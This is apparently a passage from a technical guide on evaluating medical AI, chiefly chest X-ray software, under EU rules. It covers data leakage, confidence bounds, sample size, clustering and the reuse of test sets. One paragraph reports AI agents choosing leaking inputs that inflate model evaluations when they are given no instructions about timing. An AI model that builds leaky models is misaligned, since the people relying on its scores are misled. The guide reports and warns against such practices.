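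Leakage between training and test data can make a nearly useless model look promising. *Limits of Predicting Colorectal Cancer PDX Engraftment* covers 1,007 attempts to establish tumour samples in laboratory animals. Models that predicted whether an attempt would succeed had an AUC of about 0.69 when attempts with the same tumour could appear in both the training and test data, but only 0.55 when they could not.

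Developers often have the information they need to keep test data separate from training data. A popular malaria benchmark contains 27,558 cell images from about 200 patient slides, and every filename includes the slide's identifier. Most researchers split it by cell anyway, according to *MalariaNet*.

Possible signs of overlap between test and training data include unusually high accuracy, very smooth learning curves and hardly any confusion between classes, as *On the Evaluation Protocol of Gesture Recognition for UAV-based Rescue Operation* (2026) notes. An easy task can produce all of these too, so repeating the split by patient and comparing the scores, or rescoring the model without the overlapping cases, is more informative. In *Using Natural Language Processing to Identify Adverse Drug Events*, 18 of 217 test notes came from patients in the training set. Leaving them out did not lower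 the results, so a small overlap may do little harm.

The remedy is to assign each patient, including repeat admissions and follow-up films, entirely to either the training data or the test data. This takes some care when a patient has moved between hospitals and has a different number at each. *A Critical Methodological Review of Clinical Scores, Machine Learning* recommends describing the grouping explicitly, which studies of childhood appendicitis rarely do. An assessor should therefore ask for the number of patients as well as the number of films.

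Devices can cause the same kind of leakage. If most films of collapsed lungs in the data come from one trauma unit's machine, the software may treat that machine's image style as evidence of a collapse. This shortcut would raise the software's score on a test set with films from the same machine, but holding out all films from some machines for testing would expose it.

### Duplicates and near-duplicates

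Sharma copied 20% of the test cases, with their labels, into the training data. The AUC rose by 0.015 on average, and by more for random forests (0.026) than for logistic regression (0.007). Roth compared six algorithms and likewise found that those best able to memorise individual cases gained the most. These results are a reason to be particularly careful with large neural networks, although neither researcher tested any.

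Exact copies are easy to find because identical files have the same hash, a short code computed from their contents. Near-duplicates are harder to detect. A hospital may export one film twice with different brightness settings, or a purchased collection may include films that the provider already has. Engineers interviewed for *Data Leakage in Automotive Perception* (2026) count very similar images as leakage too. The provider can use a program to compare every test film with every training film, then inspect the most similar pairs. If the provider started from a pretrained model, that model's training data may also have included test images. *Data Leakage in Visual Datasets* (2025) found this problem in every benchmark it examined.

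Developers sometimes create the duplicates themselves. If only 5% of films show a collapse, they may copy those films to balance the classes. If they do this before splitting the data, copies of one film can end up in both the training and test sets. In Roth's experiments, oversampling before the split inflated the AUC by 0.069 with 2,000 cases and by 0.247 with only 50. SMOTE, a variant that generates artificial cases similar to the real ones, was no safer. A sign of this error is that the sets together contain more films than the provider collected. Developers should split the data first and then copy only training films.

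### Preprocessing and feature selection before the split

Before training, developers usually put measurements on a common scale and fill in missing values. Textbooks warn against calculating these adjustments from all the data, because the test cases then influence them, but this usually inflates test scores very little. Sharma found almost no inflation from scaling or from filling gaps with the median, and Roth found negligible inflation in nine similar conditions. In the tumour study, preprocessing on all the data added less than 0.01 to the AUC.

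A preprocessing step that uses the labels can inflate test results if it is calculated from all the data, including the test set. In target encoding, developers replace a category, such as the referring ward, with the share of its cases that are positive. If a ward has only two films and one is in the test set, half of the ward's value comes from the label that the software is supposed to predict. Sharma tested this with random categories that contained no real information. Calculating the shares from all the data still raised the AUC by 0.024 on average, and by 0.059 in a further test with about two cases per category.

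Feature selection can leak information about the test data for a similar reason. Among hundreds of meaningless features, a few will match the test labels by chance, and a developer who selects features using all the labels will tend to keep those few. Roth found a negligible effect in ordinary data sets but an average inflation of 0.018 when the number of features exceeded a tenth of the number of cases.

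This leak is easiest to see in the code, where the selection or encoding comes before the split. Developers can also check for it by shuffling the labels among patients and rerunning the whole process. With no real relation left to learn, the AUC should be about 0.5, and a clearly higher value points to a leak. Developers can prevent the leak by splitting the data first, calculating every adjustment from the training data alone, and applying it unchanged to the test data. This takes almost no extra work, so providers have no good reason to skip it, even for scaling. However, an assessor with limited time should first ask about shared patients and the use of labels.

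### Inputs that encode the outcome

Splitting the data carefully does not prevent leakage if an input already contains the answer. For *Diagnostic Codes in AI Prediction Models and Label Leakage*, Ramadan, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained models to predict deaths in hospital using only diagnostic billing codes. They used 422,534 admissions to one American hospital, split them by date and kept training patients out of the test set. The best model had an AUC of 0.976, but its strongest predictors included the codes for brain death and palliative care, which hospitals finalise only after the patient has left or died.

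The mistake is common. Ramadan and colleagues reviewed 100 studies that used versions of this database, MIMIC. Of the 92 that predicted an event during the same admission, 37 used such codes, even though the database's documentation warns against it. In *Variable-aware representation, not relation typing, explains the performance of an event-graph model* (2026), another team reports catching a similar error in its own work. An earlier version of its mortality model had used the total length of the intensive-care stay, which nobody knows until the stay ends. The team replaced all its earlier results.

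In X-rays, a chest drain can have the same effect. Doctors insert one to treat a collapsed lung, so software that recognises drains will score well on treated patients but may miss untreated ones, for whom an alarm matters most. A sharp drop in sensitivity on films without a drain reveals the problem. In tabular data, the signs are an implausibly high score and one or two inputs that account for most of it.

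To prevent this leak, the provider should first define the moment of prediction and then check whether each input would be available by then. Ramadan and colleagues recommend using the time when the record system stored each value, because other timestamps can be misleading. They also suggest publishing a short statement of when each kind of input becomes available.

This check matters more as AI agents take over model building. In *LeakBench*, Bao, Jiang and colleagues (2026) asked agents to build models that predict death in hospital. In September 2026, DeepSeek Flash and GPT-6 Astra chose leaking inputs in all ten runs when they had no instruction about timing, and in none when told to predict at admission. A chat run with Claude Fable 5.1 did not leak in either case. Models tested in August had often leaked despite the instruction. Bao and colleagues also found that a leak may barely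 change the AUC, so a plausible score does not prove that a model is free of leaks. Their checking program traces each input back to its source columns and rejects any input whose origin is undeclared. It still caught leaking inputs after they were renamed, whereas a filter that checked only names failed.

### Future data used to predict the past

A random split of films from 2020 to 2026 puts some later films in the training set and some earlier ones in the test set. In real use, software never has training data from the future. If equipment or patients change over the years, this kind of test makes the task look easier than it will be after the sale.

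Roth measured the effect on 14 data sets with real timestamps. A test that follows time order usually leaves less data for training, which by itself lowers the score, so Roth compared it with a random split of the same size. The random split overstated the AUC by 0.023 on average, but only eight of the 14 data sets showed an overstatement, and it was largest in credit card fraud. On 92 sets of currency prices, which Roth expected to contain no usable pattern over time, the difference was close to zero. A gap that remains after the sizes are matched is the sign of this leak, and the remedy is to hold out the most recent period.

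Dates can also be out of order within individual records. *Challenges and recommendations for Electronic Health Records data extraction and preparation* (2025) warns against including data from after the event, such as measurements taken after the onset of sepsis. *Leakage- and Label-Aware Benchmarking of Class-Imbalance Strategies* (2026) found that 32% of the X-rays in one benchmark carried labels from a later hospital admission. Comparing each label's date with its X-ray's date would reveal such errors.

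### Overlapping windows and a test in two mines

Developers who work with sensors often cut a long recording into overlapping windows and treat each window as a separate example. If a window contains L measurements and a new one starts every s measurements, neighbouring windows share (L − s)/L of their content. Platte, Thomanek and colleagues (2026), in *Accountable and uncertainty-aware evaluation of sensor-based AI under distribution shift*, used windows of up to 700 measurements that could start one measurement apart. When 700-measurement windows start one measurement apart, neighbours share 99.86% of their content (699/700), so a random split puts a near-copy of most test windows into the training set.

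Their system locates people in mines, where satellite navigation does not work, from small local distortions in the Earth's magnetic field. Two people carried three smartphones through a historic silver mine in Germany. A neural network learned to assign each window to one of 95 classes, most of them a stretch of tunnel and a walking direction. The team repeated the training and the first three stages of testing in a former uranium mine, with five phones and 40 classes. The full scheme has four stages:

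1. **Random split:** the test windows come from the same recordings as the training windows.
2. **New device:** they come from a phone that supplied no training data.
3. **New person:** both the person and the phone are absent from the training data.
4. **Later time:** the team tests the unchanged models on recordings made years later, with a new phone and a held-out person.

The score is macro-averaged precision, which is the share of predictions of each class that are correct, averaged over all classes. Random guessing would score 1/95, or about 0.01.

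In the silver mine, Platte and colleagues trained 112 configurations (combinations of settings such as window length and network size) under each of the first three stages. Median precision was 0.99 with a random split, 0.80 with a new phone and 0.53 with a new person. For the same configuration, the random split overstated precision by a median of 0.14 for a new phone and 0.41 for a new person. Overlap between windows explains part of this gap. When the team started a window every 100 measurements instead of every two, the random-split score fell by a median of 0.26, although the larger step also left fewer training examples.

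The random split was also a poor guide for choosing a model. Among the 83 configurations that scored above 0.95 on it, those with higher scores tended to do worse with new phones and people. For the most informative magnetic inputs, adding the phone's tilt raised the random-split score but lowered the scores for new phones and people. Platte and colleagues therefore report the random-split score only as an upper bound, together with the window overlap.

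For the fourth stage, the team returned to the silver mine after 34 months with an iPhone released after they had trained the models. They could reach only 42 of the 95 classes. On these, the best type of input had a median precision of 0.42, about 18 times the chance level of 1/42. Calculated over all 95 classes, precision fell from 0.66 to 0.19, but half of that drop came from the classes they could not reach, so at most 23 of the 47 percentage points reflect a real change in the magnetic signals. The team also counted how often a model predicted one of the 53 unreachable classes, an error that the precision on the other 42 does not capture. With two types of input, this happened in more than 40% of predictions.

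### Why a good average was not enough

A neural network starts training from random parameters and processes the data in random order, so training the same configuration twice gives two different models, and a company may deploy the worse one. Platte and colleagues trained some configurations up to 299 times and based their roll-out rule on the 5% quantile, the score that about 95% of the runs exceed. This score must be higher than a chosen multiple of the chance level, and they tried five and ten. In the fourth stage, the 95% quantile of the share of predictions for unreachable classes must also be below 0.279, half of what random guessing would produce.

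One configuration in the silver mine shows why they rejected the mean. Of its 77 runs, 43 produced working models with a precision between 0.07 and 0.75. The other 34 produced models that predicted a single class every time, with a precision of 0.0003. The mean was still 0.325, about 31 times chance, because the working models were precise enough to offset the failures. The configuration also easily passed a standard significance test. But its 5% quantile was 0.0003, about 3% of the chance level, because the 5% quantile of 77 runs lies between the fourth and fifth worst, which were both failures. A company that trained this configuration once would have had a 44% risk of getting a useless model.

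A more stable configuration met the rule. Over 299 runs, its 5% quantile was 0.949 with a new phone and 0.392 after 34 months. Both values are above the limit of 0.238, which is ten times chance.

The rule can miss rare failures. In another configuration, 8 of 282 runs had a precision of about 0.70 instead of 0.94, but because they made up less than 5% of the runs, the 5% quantile was still 0.932. The rule also requires enough runs. With 59 runs, the probability that all of them lie above the true 5% quantile is 0.95⁵⁹, or just under 5%, so the worst run can serve as a cautious lower limit for that quantile. For this system, 59 runs would take 22 hours on one graphics processor.

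For a conformity assessment, the threshold is the weaker part of the proposal. A precision of 0.392 means that most of the model's predictions for a typical class are wrong. This is far better than guessing but may still be useless to a rescue team, and Article 9 requires thresholds that suit the intended purpose. The quantile is also less important for a provider that sells one finished model, because testing that model directly would reveal a collapse. It is valuable when the provider plans to retrain the model for updates or individual customers.

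Repeated training does not measure differences between people, since the study had only two people per mine. It also does not measure the effect of choosing different test locations. In the fourth stage, the mix of classes alone could shift the 5% quantile by about 0.08, several times the spread between runs.

The study also shows why test records matter. In the uranium mine, one configuration had scored 0.825 in a single run, but 78 repeats gave a median of 0.648. Platte and colleagues could not tell whether chance or a different test set-up explained the difference, because the logs did not record which phone or person was held out. They also found that two analysis files had multiplied some scores by 0.7 or 0.8 for no stated reason, and they undid the scaling. The test logs that Annex IV requires should let an assessor catch such problems.

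### What strict splits cost

If a developer has 2,000 films from each of five hospitals, holding out one hospital removes a fifth of the training data. The resulting model may be worse than one trained on everything, so a low score can reflect the smaller training set as well as the unfamiliar hospital. The developer can apply Roth's control for time here too, by training a second model on an equally large random selection of patients from all five hospitals and comparing the scores.

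The developer can also train five models, leaving out a different hospital each time, and then train the final version on all five hospitals. This uses the data efficiently and gives five results instead of one. But those results evaluate the training method rather than the finished software, which was trained on films from every hospital. For the "independent evaluation", the provider still needs data that played no part in building the final version, such as the 8,000 films from ten hospitals. If any of those ten hospitals also supplied training films, the provider should report that hospital's results separately.

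If the provider holds out only one hospital, it cannot tell whether the result is typical, because it has no measure of how much hospitals differ. Adding more films from that hospital would make its result more precise but would not show whether other hospitals would give similar results.

### What data from a single site can support

Some providers have no second hospital to hold out. They can still make claims, but each claim depends on what they kept apart.

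| What the provider holds out | What the score describes |
|---|---|
| Random films | An upper bound, if patients have several films each |
| Patients | New patients at the same hospital, on the same machines and in the same period |
| Patients and the latest months | New patients at that hospital in the near future |
| Patients and one machine | New patients on another machine at that hospital |

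Kapoor and Narayanan count dependence between training and test data as leakage only if the claim is about data without that dependence. By that standard, a hospital that develops software for its own use can test it on data from new patients and later months at the same hospital. Such a hospital may be a provider under the Act.

A company with films from only one hospital is in a weaker position if it wants to sell in five countries. Kapoor and Narayanan cite pneumonia software that did not generalize from one hospital's images to another's because the hospitals produced them in subtly different ways. Unless the company limits the intended purpose to its one hospital, it needs labelled films from others, though far fewer than it would need to train a new model.

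## Choosing the sample size and the pass mark

Suppose no information has leaked from the provider's 8,000 test films, and the software finds 360 of the 400 collapsed lungs, a sensitivity of 0.90. The claim is about films that hospitals have yet to take, and 0.90 is only an estimate of the sensitivity on those films, because another 400 patients with collapsed lungs would have given a slightly different score.

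*New Report*, the US standards agency NIST's February 2026 summary of one of its publications, distinguishes "benchmark accuracy" from "generalized accuracy". Generalized accuracy needs a wider margin of error because it must also allow for chance in the selection of test items. *False Promises in Medical Imaging AI?* (2025) reports that over half of the papers it examined from a 2023 medical imaging conference gave no measure of uncertainty.

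### A pass rule for the lower bound

The simplest rule would pass the software if its measured sensitivity were at least 0.85, the provider's minimum. But with 100 positive cases, software with a true sensitivity of only 0.82 would pass about one time in four. A safer rule requires the lower confidence bound to exceed 0.85. This bound is a cautious estimate that, at 97.5% confidence, lies above the true value in about 2.5% of repeated tests. Under this rule, the same software would pass less than 1% of the time.

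Korevaar, Gopalakrishna and colleagues recommend this rule for medical tests in *Targeted test evaluation* (2019), and apply it to specificity as well as sensitivity. A sensitivity requirement alone achieves little, since a provider can reach any sensitivity by making the software raise more alarms. The X-ray software must therefore also meet a minimum specificity, say 0.80. If it has a 90% chance of meeting each requirement, and the two results are independent, it has an 81% chance of meeting both.

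Article 9 requires the provider to set metrics and thresholds before testing. The provider should also fix the confidence level and the formula then, because either can determine whether a close result passes. Korevaar and colleagues cite a review of 126 diagnostic accuracy studies, only 12% of which reported a statistical test of a hypothesis related to their aims.

Regulators do not always require the lower bound to be above the pass mark. *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* reports the trial of a system that detects diabetic eye disease, the first autonomous AI diagnostic system that the US Food and Drug Administration authorised. Its sensitivity was 87.2%, above the preset mark of 85%, but the 95% interval ran from 81.8% to 91.2%, so the lower bound was below the mark.

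### The Wilson interval

For a score p̂ on n cases, the Wilson interval runs between the two values of

(p̂ + z²/2n ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

where z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. The interval contains every true value that would make the observed score unsurprising, meaning that the score lies within 1.96 standard errors of it.

If the software detects 360 of 400 cases, the interval is (0.9048 ± 0.0298)/1.0096, or about 0.867 to 0.926. The lower bound is above 0.85, so the software meets the sensitivity requirement. If it detects 90 of 100, the measured sensitivity is the same, but the interval is about 0.826 to 0.945, so the software does not pass.

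Many textbooks give a simpler formula, p̂ ± 1.96√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n), which relies on the central limit theorem (CLT). *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) tested this formula and the Wilson interval on simulated results with known true values. With 100 cases, the simple formula's 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time, and it did worse with fewer cases. Wilson intervals performed well throughout, as did Bayesian intervals that treat all true values as equally likely beforehand. The paper is about language models, but the arithmetic is the same for any pass-or-fail result.

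### One-sided and two-sided bounds

A two-sided 95% interval leaves a 2.5% risk of error at each end, so its lower end is a one-sided 97.5% bound. A one-sided 95% bound puts the whole 5% at the lower end and uses z = 1.645. Using the one-sided 95% bound raises the lower bound from 0.867 to 0.873 for 360 of 400, and from 0.826 to 0.840 for 90 of 100.

A one-sided bound suits a minimum requirement because the provider need not show that sensitivity is below an upper limit. The right confidence level is less clear. Korevaar and colleagues use 95% in their worked example, whereas the trial in *Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system*, also of software for diabetic eye disease, used 97.5%. The stricter level seems the better default for a high-risk system. It also gives the same lower limit as the two-sided 95% interval that most readers expect.

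### How many cases to collect

The required number of positive cases depends on the minimum p₀, the sensitivity p₁ that the provider expects, and the chance of failure it will accept if p₁ is correct:

n = (z₁√(p₀(1 − p₀)) + z₂√(p₁(1 − p₁)))² / (p₁ − p₀)²

For a 97.5% bound and a 10% chance of failure, z₁ is 1.96 and z₂ is 1.28. With a minimum sensitivity of 0.85 and an expected sensitivity of 0.90, the provider needs 471 cases of collapsed lung. With the 400 it has, the chance of passing is about 86%. With only 100, software with a true sensitivity of 0.90 would fail about two times in three.

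The sample size depends most on the margin between p₀ and p₁, because the formula divides by the square of that margin. The provider would need only 96 cases if the true sensitivity were 0.95, but 3,197 if it were 0.87. An optimistic forecast of sensitivity therefore requires fewer test cases but increases the risk of failing the test.

Vardanega, Bobrowska and colleagues (2026), in *Minimally acceptable criteria and required sample size for an accuracy study*, found that a study needs a much larger sample when the expected sensitivity is only slightly above the minimum. They planned a study of a prenatal blood test for sickle cell disease in England, where about 6,200 women a year would be eligible, and set the minimum sensitivity at 96%. If they expected 96.5%, they would need 12,448 affected pregnancies, which would mean testing 315,824 women. If they expected 99%, they would need 225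 affected pregnancies and would have to test 5,709 women.

Rules of thumb for sample size can mislead. In a simulation of COVID-19 tests, *Examining the effect of evaluation sample size on the sensitivity and specificity* found little improvement beyond about 250 cases. That figure depends on the simulation's targets and pass rule, and it would be too low for the X-ray software.

### Cases from the same hospital

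These calculations assume that the cases are independent, which *Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis* (2026) describes as usual in medical imaging. But films from one hospital come from the same machines, staff and local population. If the software works poorly with one hospital's machines, it will miss many collapsed lungs there, and each further film from that hospital adds less new information.

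The design effect measures this loss. *Intraclass Correlation and Variance in the Characteristics of Primary Care Patients* gives it as 1 + (m − 1)r, where m is the average number of cases per hospital and r is the correlation between cases from the same hospital. An r of 0 means outcomes at the same hospital are no more alike than outcomes at different hospitals, and an r of 1 means all outcomes at the same hospital are identical. At an average sensitivity of 0.90, an r of 0.05 implies that the system's true sensitivity varies between hospitals with a standard deviation of about 7 percentage points.

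The provider's ten hospitals supplied 40 cases of collapsed lung each, so the design effect is 1 + 39 × 0.05 = 2.95. The 400 cases therefore carry about as much information as 400/2.95, or 136, independent ones. Using 136 as n in the Wilson formula gives an approximate lower bound of 0.838, so the software no longer passes. The one-sided 95% bound of 0.8495 also falls short, although rounding it to 0.85 would make it look like a pass.

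The table shows how the bound changes if the same 400 cases, 360 of them detected, come from more or fewer hospitals.

| Hospitals | Cases at each | Design effect | Effective sample | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 10 | 1.45 | 276 | 0.859 |
| 20 | 20 | 1.95 | 205 | 0.851 |
| 10 | 40 | 2.95 | 136 | 0.838 |
| 5 | 80 | 4.95 | 81 | 0.815 |

Collecting more films from the same ten hospitals would help only a little. With k hospitals, the effective sample can never exceed k/r, here 10/0.05 = 200, however many films each one supplies. For example, if the software correctly clears 6,840 of the 7,600 films without a collapse, the simple 95% interval for specificity is 0.893 to 0.907. But with 760 such films per hospital and the same r, the 7,600 films are equivalent to only about 195 independent ones, and the lower bound falls to about 0.85.

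Like cases from one site, several films of one patient form a cluster, and so do variations on one test request. *EU-Agent-Bench* (2025), which measures whether AI agents break EU law, includes 600 variations on 60 original requests and widens its intervals to account for the clustering.

r is the weakest part of the calculation because the provider has to estimate it from differences between only ten hospital scores. By the usual formula for normally distributed data, the true standard deviation between sites could be anywhere from 0.7 to 1.8 times the measured one. If r were 0.02, the lower bound would be 0.854 and the software would pass; at 0.10, the bound would be 0.816. One precaution is to replace 1.96 with 2.26, from Student's t distribution, to allow for having only ten sites. With an r of 0.05, this lowers the bound to about 0.826.

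Bowyer and colleagues found that applying a standard clustering correction to the simple formula still gave intervals that were too narrow in small samples. Of the methods they compared, only a Bayesian model that explicitly included the clusters was accurate at every sample size. When planning the test, a provider can also borrow r from larger studies. *Observed intra-cluster correlation coefficients in a cluster survey sample of patient encounters* found that such values were mostly stable over time in Australian general practice, where there were many clusters. But those values described patients and their treatment, and software errors may cluster differently, so adding hospitals is the more reliable solution.

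### When the software makes no errors

If the software finds all 60 collapsed lungs on films from portable machines, the simple formula gives an interval of zero width, as if the sensitivity were certain to be 1. The rule of three gives a more sensible answer. If the true miss rate is q, the probability of no misses in n independent cases is (1 − q)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − q) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small q, ln(1 − q) is about −q, so q is about 3/n.

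With 60 cases, the miss rate could therefore be as high as 3/60, or 5%, at one-sided 95% confidence. At 97.5% confidence, the 3 becomes 3.7 and the limit is about 6%. A provider that wants to show a miss rate below 1% needs about 300 cases with no misses. If there is even one miss, the rule no longer applies and the provider should go back to the Wilson interval. Clustering weakens this result too.

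### Errors in the reference labels

The test compares the software's answers with labels from radiologists, who also make mistakes. Suppose 400 of the 8,000 films truly show a collapse. The radiologists recognise 380 of them and wrongly label 76 of the other 7,600 films as positive, an error rate of 1%. The test set then has 456 films labelled positive. Perfect software would flag the 380 real collapses among them and score 380/456, or 0.83, which is below the minimum of 0.85. Adding more films with the same rate of labelling errors would not raise this score.

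Label errors can also inflate a score. If the software learned from the same radiologists' labels and reproduced all their mistakes, it would score 1.00 on this test while missing 20 real collapses.

In the second eye-disease trial, the software's sensitivity was 97.3% against one reference standard and 79.6% against another, although the same reading centre provided both. With a minimum of 85%, the software would have passed against the first and failed against the second. The X-ray claim therefore specifies collapses visible to a panel of radiologists.

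To reduce label errors, the provider can have several radiologists label each film without seeing the software's output, and compare a sample of films with CT scans. If the provider rechecks films on which the software and the labels disagree, it should also recheck a random sample of those on which they agree. Rechecking only the disagreements would correct some of the software's apparent errors but miss every mistake that the software shares with the radiologists.

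Using another AI system to produce the labels is cheaper but adds a source of bias. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, studied language models that grade the output of people or other models. Treating their grades as human grades led to false findings. For many common measures of agreement, the risk was highest when the AI's agreement with human graders was "almost perfect". Arawjo recommends prediction-powered inference, which uses a smaller set of human labels to estimate the AI's bias and correct for it. In its simplest form, the corrected average is the average AI grade over all items plus the average difference (human minus AI) on the items both have graded. Arawjo's software gives no statistics with fewer than 15 human labels.

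### Justifying the minimum

None of these calculations explains why the minimum should be 0.85. A provider can base the minimum on the harm that errors cause, on current human practice or on comparable systems.

Korevaar and colleagues give an example based on harm, from a study of rules for diagnosing streptococcal throat infections in children. The researchers assumed that 35 of every 100 children with a sore throat had the infection, and they wanted doctors to prescribe antibiotics to at most 40 of the 100. Experts had suggested a sensitivity of at least 80% to 90%. At 85%, about 30 infected children would receive antibiotics, so at most 10 of the 65 uninfected children could receive them unnecessarily. The minimum specificity was therefore 55/65, or about 85%.

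The objection is that someone still has to decide how much harm is acceptable. Of 84 paediatricians surveyed about the same infection, 67 would accept missing no more than 5% of cases, which implies a minimum sensitivity of 95%. In the sickle cell study, a limit of nine missed cases a year led to the minimum of 96%, while a limit of two led to 99%. The sensitivity needed to stay within a fixed limit also depends on the size of the population. In a country with ten times as many affected pregnancies, a limit of nine would require about 99.6%. Korevaar and colleagues suggest sometimes including patients in these decisions, which seems fair because patients suffer when a diagnosis is missed.

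Current practice is a more concrete standard. Vardanega and colleagues required at least 25% of the new test's positive results to be correct, because present screening identifies couples who both carry the gene, and their chance of having an affected child is 25%. For the X-ray software, the provider could measure how many collapsed lungs radiologists find on the same films during normal work. But radiologists differ, and may read more carefully when they know they are being tested. Requiring the software to match them could also preserve a poor standard of care, or be too strict for software that only gives a second opinion.

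Comparable systems are relevant to the pass mark because the Act refers to the "generally acknowledged state of the art". But their published scores come from different patients and reference standards, and are often imprecise. The Siemens product that Niehoff and colleagues tested found seven of ten collapsed lungs, which gives a Wilson interval from 0.40 to 0.89, so wide that the result could support almost any minimum. If every provider copied its competitors, the shared standard might also be too low for patients.

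The harm-based approach is the best starting point because it makes the provider state how much harm each error would cause. The other two approaches are useful checks, and a provider whose minimum is below both should have a good explanation.

Sector-specific standards could take some of this decision away from providers. A white paper by Galisai (2026) proposes that general AI standards define the process and the evidence, while sector profiles set the thresholds. A separate European standard on accuracy, EN 18229-4, is planned, but DIN, the German standards body, opened its project for it only in August 2026, according to its *AI trustworthiness framework* page.

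### The ISO/IEC 24029-3 draft

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2025) has drafted a standard, ISO/IEC DIS 24029-3, on statistical methods for assessing the robustness of neural networks. The vote on the draft has closed, but ISO still listed it as under development in mid-2026. Following it would give a provider a presumption of conformity only if the EU adopted it as a harmonised standard.

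The draft requires organisations to set thresholds before the assessment and justify them in the documentation. In one method, they measure how far performance falls under unusual conditions and compare the drop with the threshold. In another, they apply a specific change, such as typing errors, and count how many test cases fail. The draft also covers methods based on the shape of a network's outputs, but recommends using these only to compare models, since they do not show whether any one model is robust enough.

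The draft's pass rules have a gap because they compare the measured drop or failure rate directly with the threshold, without requiring a confidence bound. The draft gives no formula for the sample size. It also lets an organisation that set no threshold at the start choose one during development, based on a "baseline performance evaluation". This could tempt a provider to pick a threshold its system already meets.

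A provider can follow the draft and add the missing confidence bound itself. Suppose sensitivity may drop by at most 0.08, and the software finds 360 of 400 collapsed lungs on clean films but 340 of 400 on noisy ones. The measured drop of 0.05 is within the limit. But if the two sets show different patients, the 95% interval for the drop is about 0.004 to 0.096, even without allowing for clustering. The software fails because the upper end of that interval is above 0.08.

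The result is more precise if the noisy films are copies of the clean ones. If the noise causes the software to miss 25 collapses it found before and find 5 it had missed, the drop is still 0.05. But the same patients appear in both sets, so much of the chance variation cancels out. The interval narrows to about 0.024 to 0.076, and the software passes.

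## Repeated use of a test set and contaminated benchmarks

The pass rule for the X-ray software assumes that the provider tests one finished version once. Suppose the developers instead score fifty versions on the same 400 positive films and submit the best. Each version has a true sensitivity of 0.85, so none should pass a rule that requires a sensitivity above 0.85. As with the twenty versions compared on validation images, the highest score is partly due to luck. Each score has a standard deviation of about 0.018, so if the versions make their errors independently, the highest of fifty is on average 2.25 standard deviations above the mean, or about 0.89. That is 356 of the 400 films, which gives a lower Wilson bound of 0.856, so the software passes.

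A single version of this quality would pass less than 3% of the time, but with fifty versions, the chance that at least one passes is over 70%. This happens even though no test film has entered the training data and the developers have only looked at the scores. Researchers call this loss of independence adaptive overfitting.

### Why similar versions inflate the score less

Versions of one product are rarely independent, because developers train them on the same films and change only a few settings. In *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*, Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019) measured how similar 66 image classifiers were on ImageNet, a public collection of labelled photographs. They counted two classifiers as agreeing on an image if both were right or both were wrong. Pairs agreed on 85% of images on average, compared with the 62% expected if their errors were independent.

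Suppose that pairs of X-ray versions agree on 90% of the positive films, compared with the 74.5% that independent errors would produce. The correlation ρ between their errors is then about 0.6. The expected inflation shrinks by a factor of √(1 − ρ), from 0.040 to 0.025, because an easy set of films raises every version's score together and creates no differences for the developers to select on. The best version then scores about 0.875. It finds 350 films, four too few to pass, though slightly better luck would still let it pass.

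Mania and colleagues also calculated how many models researchers could score on ImageNet's 50,000 validation images and still be 95% sure that every score was within one percentage point of the model's true accuracy. The standard calculation gives 257,397 models, and allowing for similarity between the models raises this about fourfold. The X-ray provider has less than a hundredth as many positive cases as ImageNet has validation images, so it can reuse them far fewer times.

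### Choosing versions before or after seeing the scores

Those figures apply only if the developers fix the list of models before seeing any scores. For one such model and n cases, the probability that the measured score is wrong by more than ε is at most 2·exp(−2ε²n). For k models, the probability that at least one score is that far off is at most k times that bound. At a fixed probability, the bound on the error therefore grows roughly with √((log k)/n).

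If developers test k versions of a system on the same n examples without using the scores to design later versions, the largest error among the scores grows roughly with √(log k/n). If they use each score to design the next version, the error can grow with √(k/n) in the worst case. Going from 50 to 2,500 versions multiplies √(log k/n) by 1.4 and √(k/n) by 7.

*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes an attack that shows how repeated use of a test set can inflate a score. For example, an attacker could submit 100 lists of random answers to a test set of 400 chest X-rays, half of which show a collapsed lung, and keep the roughly 50 lists that score above 50%. Each of these is right on about 52% of the X-rays. The attacker then takes the majority answer for each X-ray, and the small advantages add up to a score of about 61%. The same method would score 50% on new X-rays, because it uses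 no medical knowledge.

A provider is unlikely to do this deliberately, but developers do something similar when they combine the versions that scored best on the test set into one system. Two-class systems are also more exposed than ImageNet classifiers, which have a thousand classes, because the worst-case bias is smaller when there are more classes. Feldman, Frostig and Hardt (2019) proved this in *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse*.

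### The reusable holdout

One remedy is to limit what the developers learn from each test. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, designed a program called Thresholdout that stands between the developers and the held-out data:

1. The developers submit a model, and the program scores it on both the training data and the held-out data.
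2. If the two scores differ by less than a threshold such as 0.04, adjusted by a little random noise, the program returns the training score. The developers learn only that the two scores are close.
3. If the difference is larger, the program returns the held-out score with noise added and deducts one from a fixed budget.
4. When the budget runs out, the program stops answering.

The noise comes from differential privacy, a method for publishing statistics that reveal very little about any individual record. Since no single case has much influence on the answers, the developers cannot tune a model to particular cases.

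Dwork and colleagues tested the program, Thresholdout, on pure noise. They generated 10,000 training cases and 10,000 held-out cases, each with 10,000 random features and a random label, so no classifier could have a true accuracy above 50%. A simulated analyst used the held-out data to check that each feature's correlation with the label was large enough and had the same sign as in the training data, then selected the 500 features with the strongest correlations. The resulting classifier scored over 63% on the same held-out data. When the analyst used Thresholdout, the reported accuracy stayed within about four percentage points of the true accuracy. In a second experiment, 20 features carried a real signal, and the analyst still found a good classifier with Thresholdout.

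The mathematical guarantee requires much more data than the experiment used. By the theorem's formula, answering fifty questions to within 5 percentage points at 95% confidence would take about five million held-out cases, even with a budget of one. In practice, large neural networks also often score almost perfectly on their training data, so the difference in step 3 would be large every time and the budget would soon run out. It would help to compare against another estimate, such as a score on separate validation data, and the theorem still holds in that case. Even so, the method suits large development data sets better than a final test with 400 positive cases.

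### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt designed a simpler remedy for Kaggle, a company that hosts machine-learning competitions. Contestants submit predictions repeatedly and see their scores on a public leaderboard. The Ladder reveals a new score only when it is clearly better than the contestant's previous best:

1. The organiser chooses a step size, say 0.02, and records the best score so far, say 0.88.
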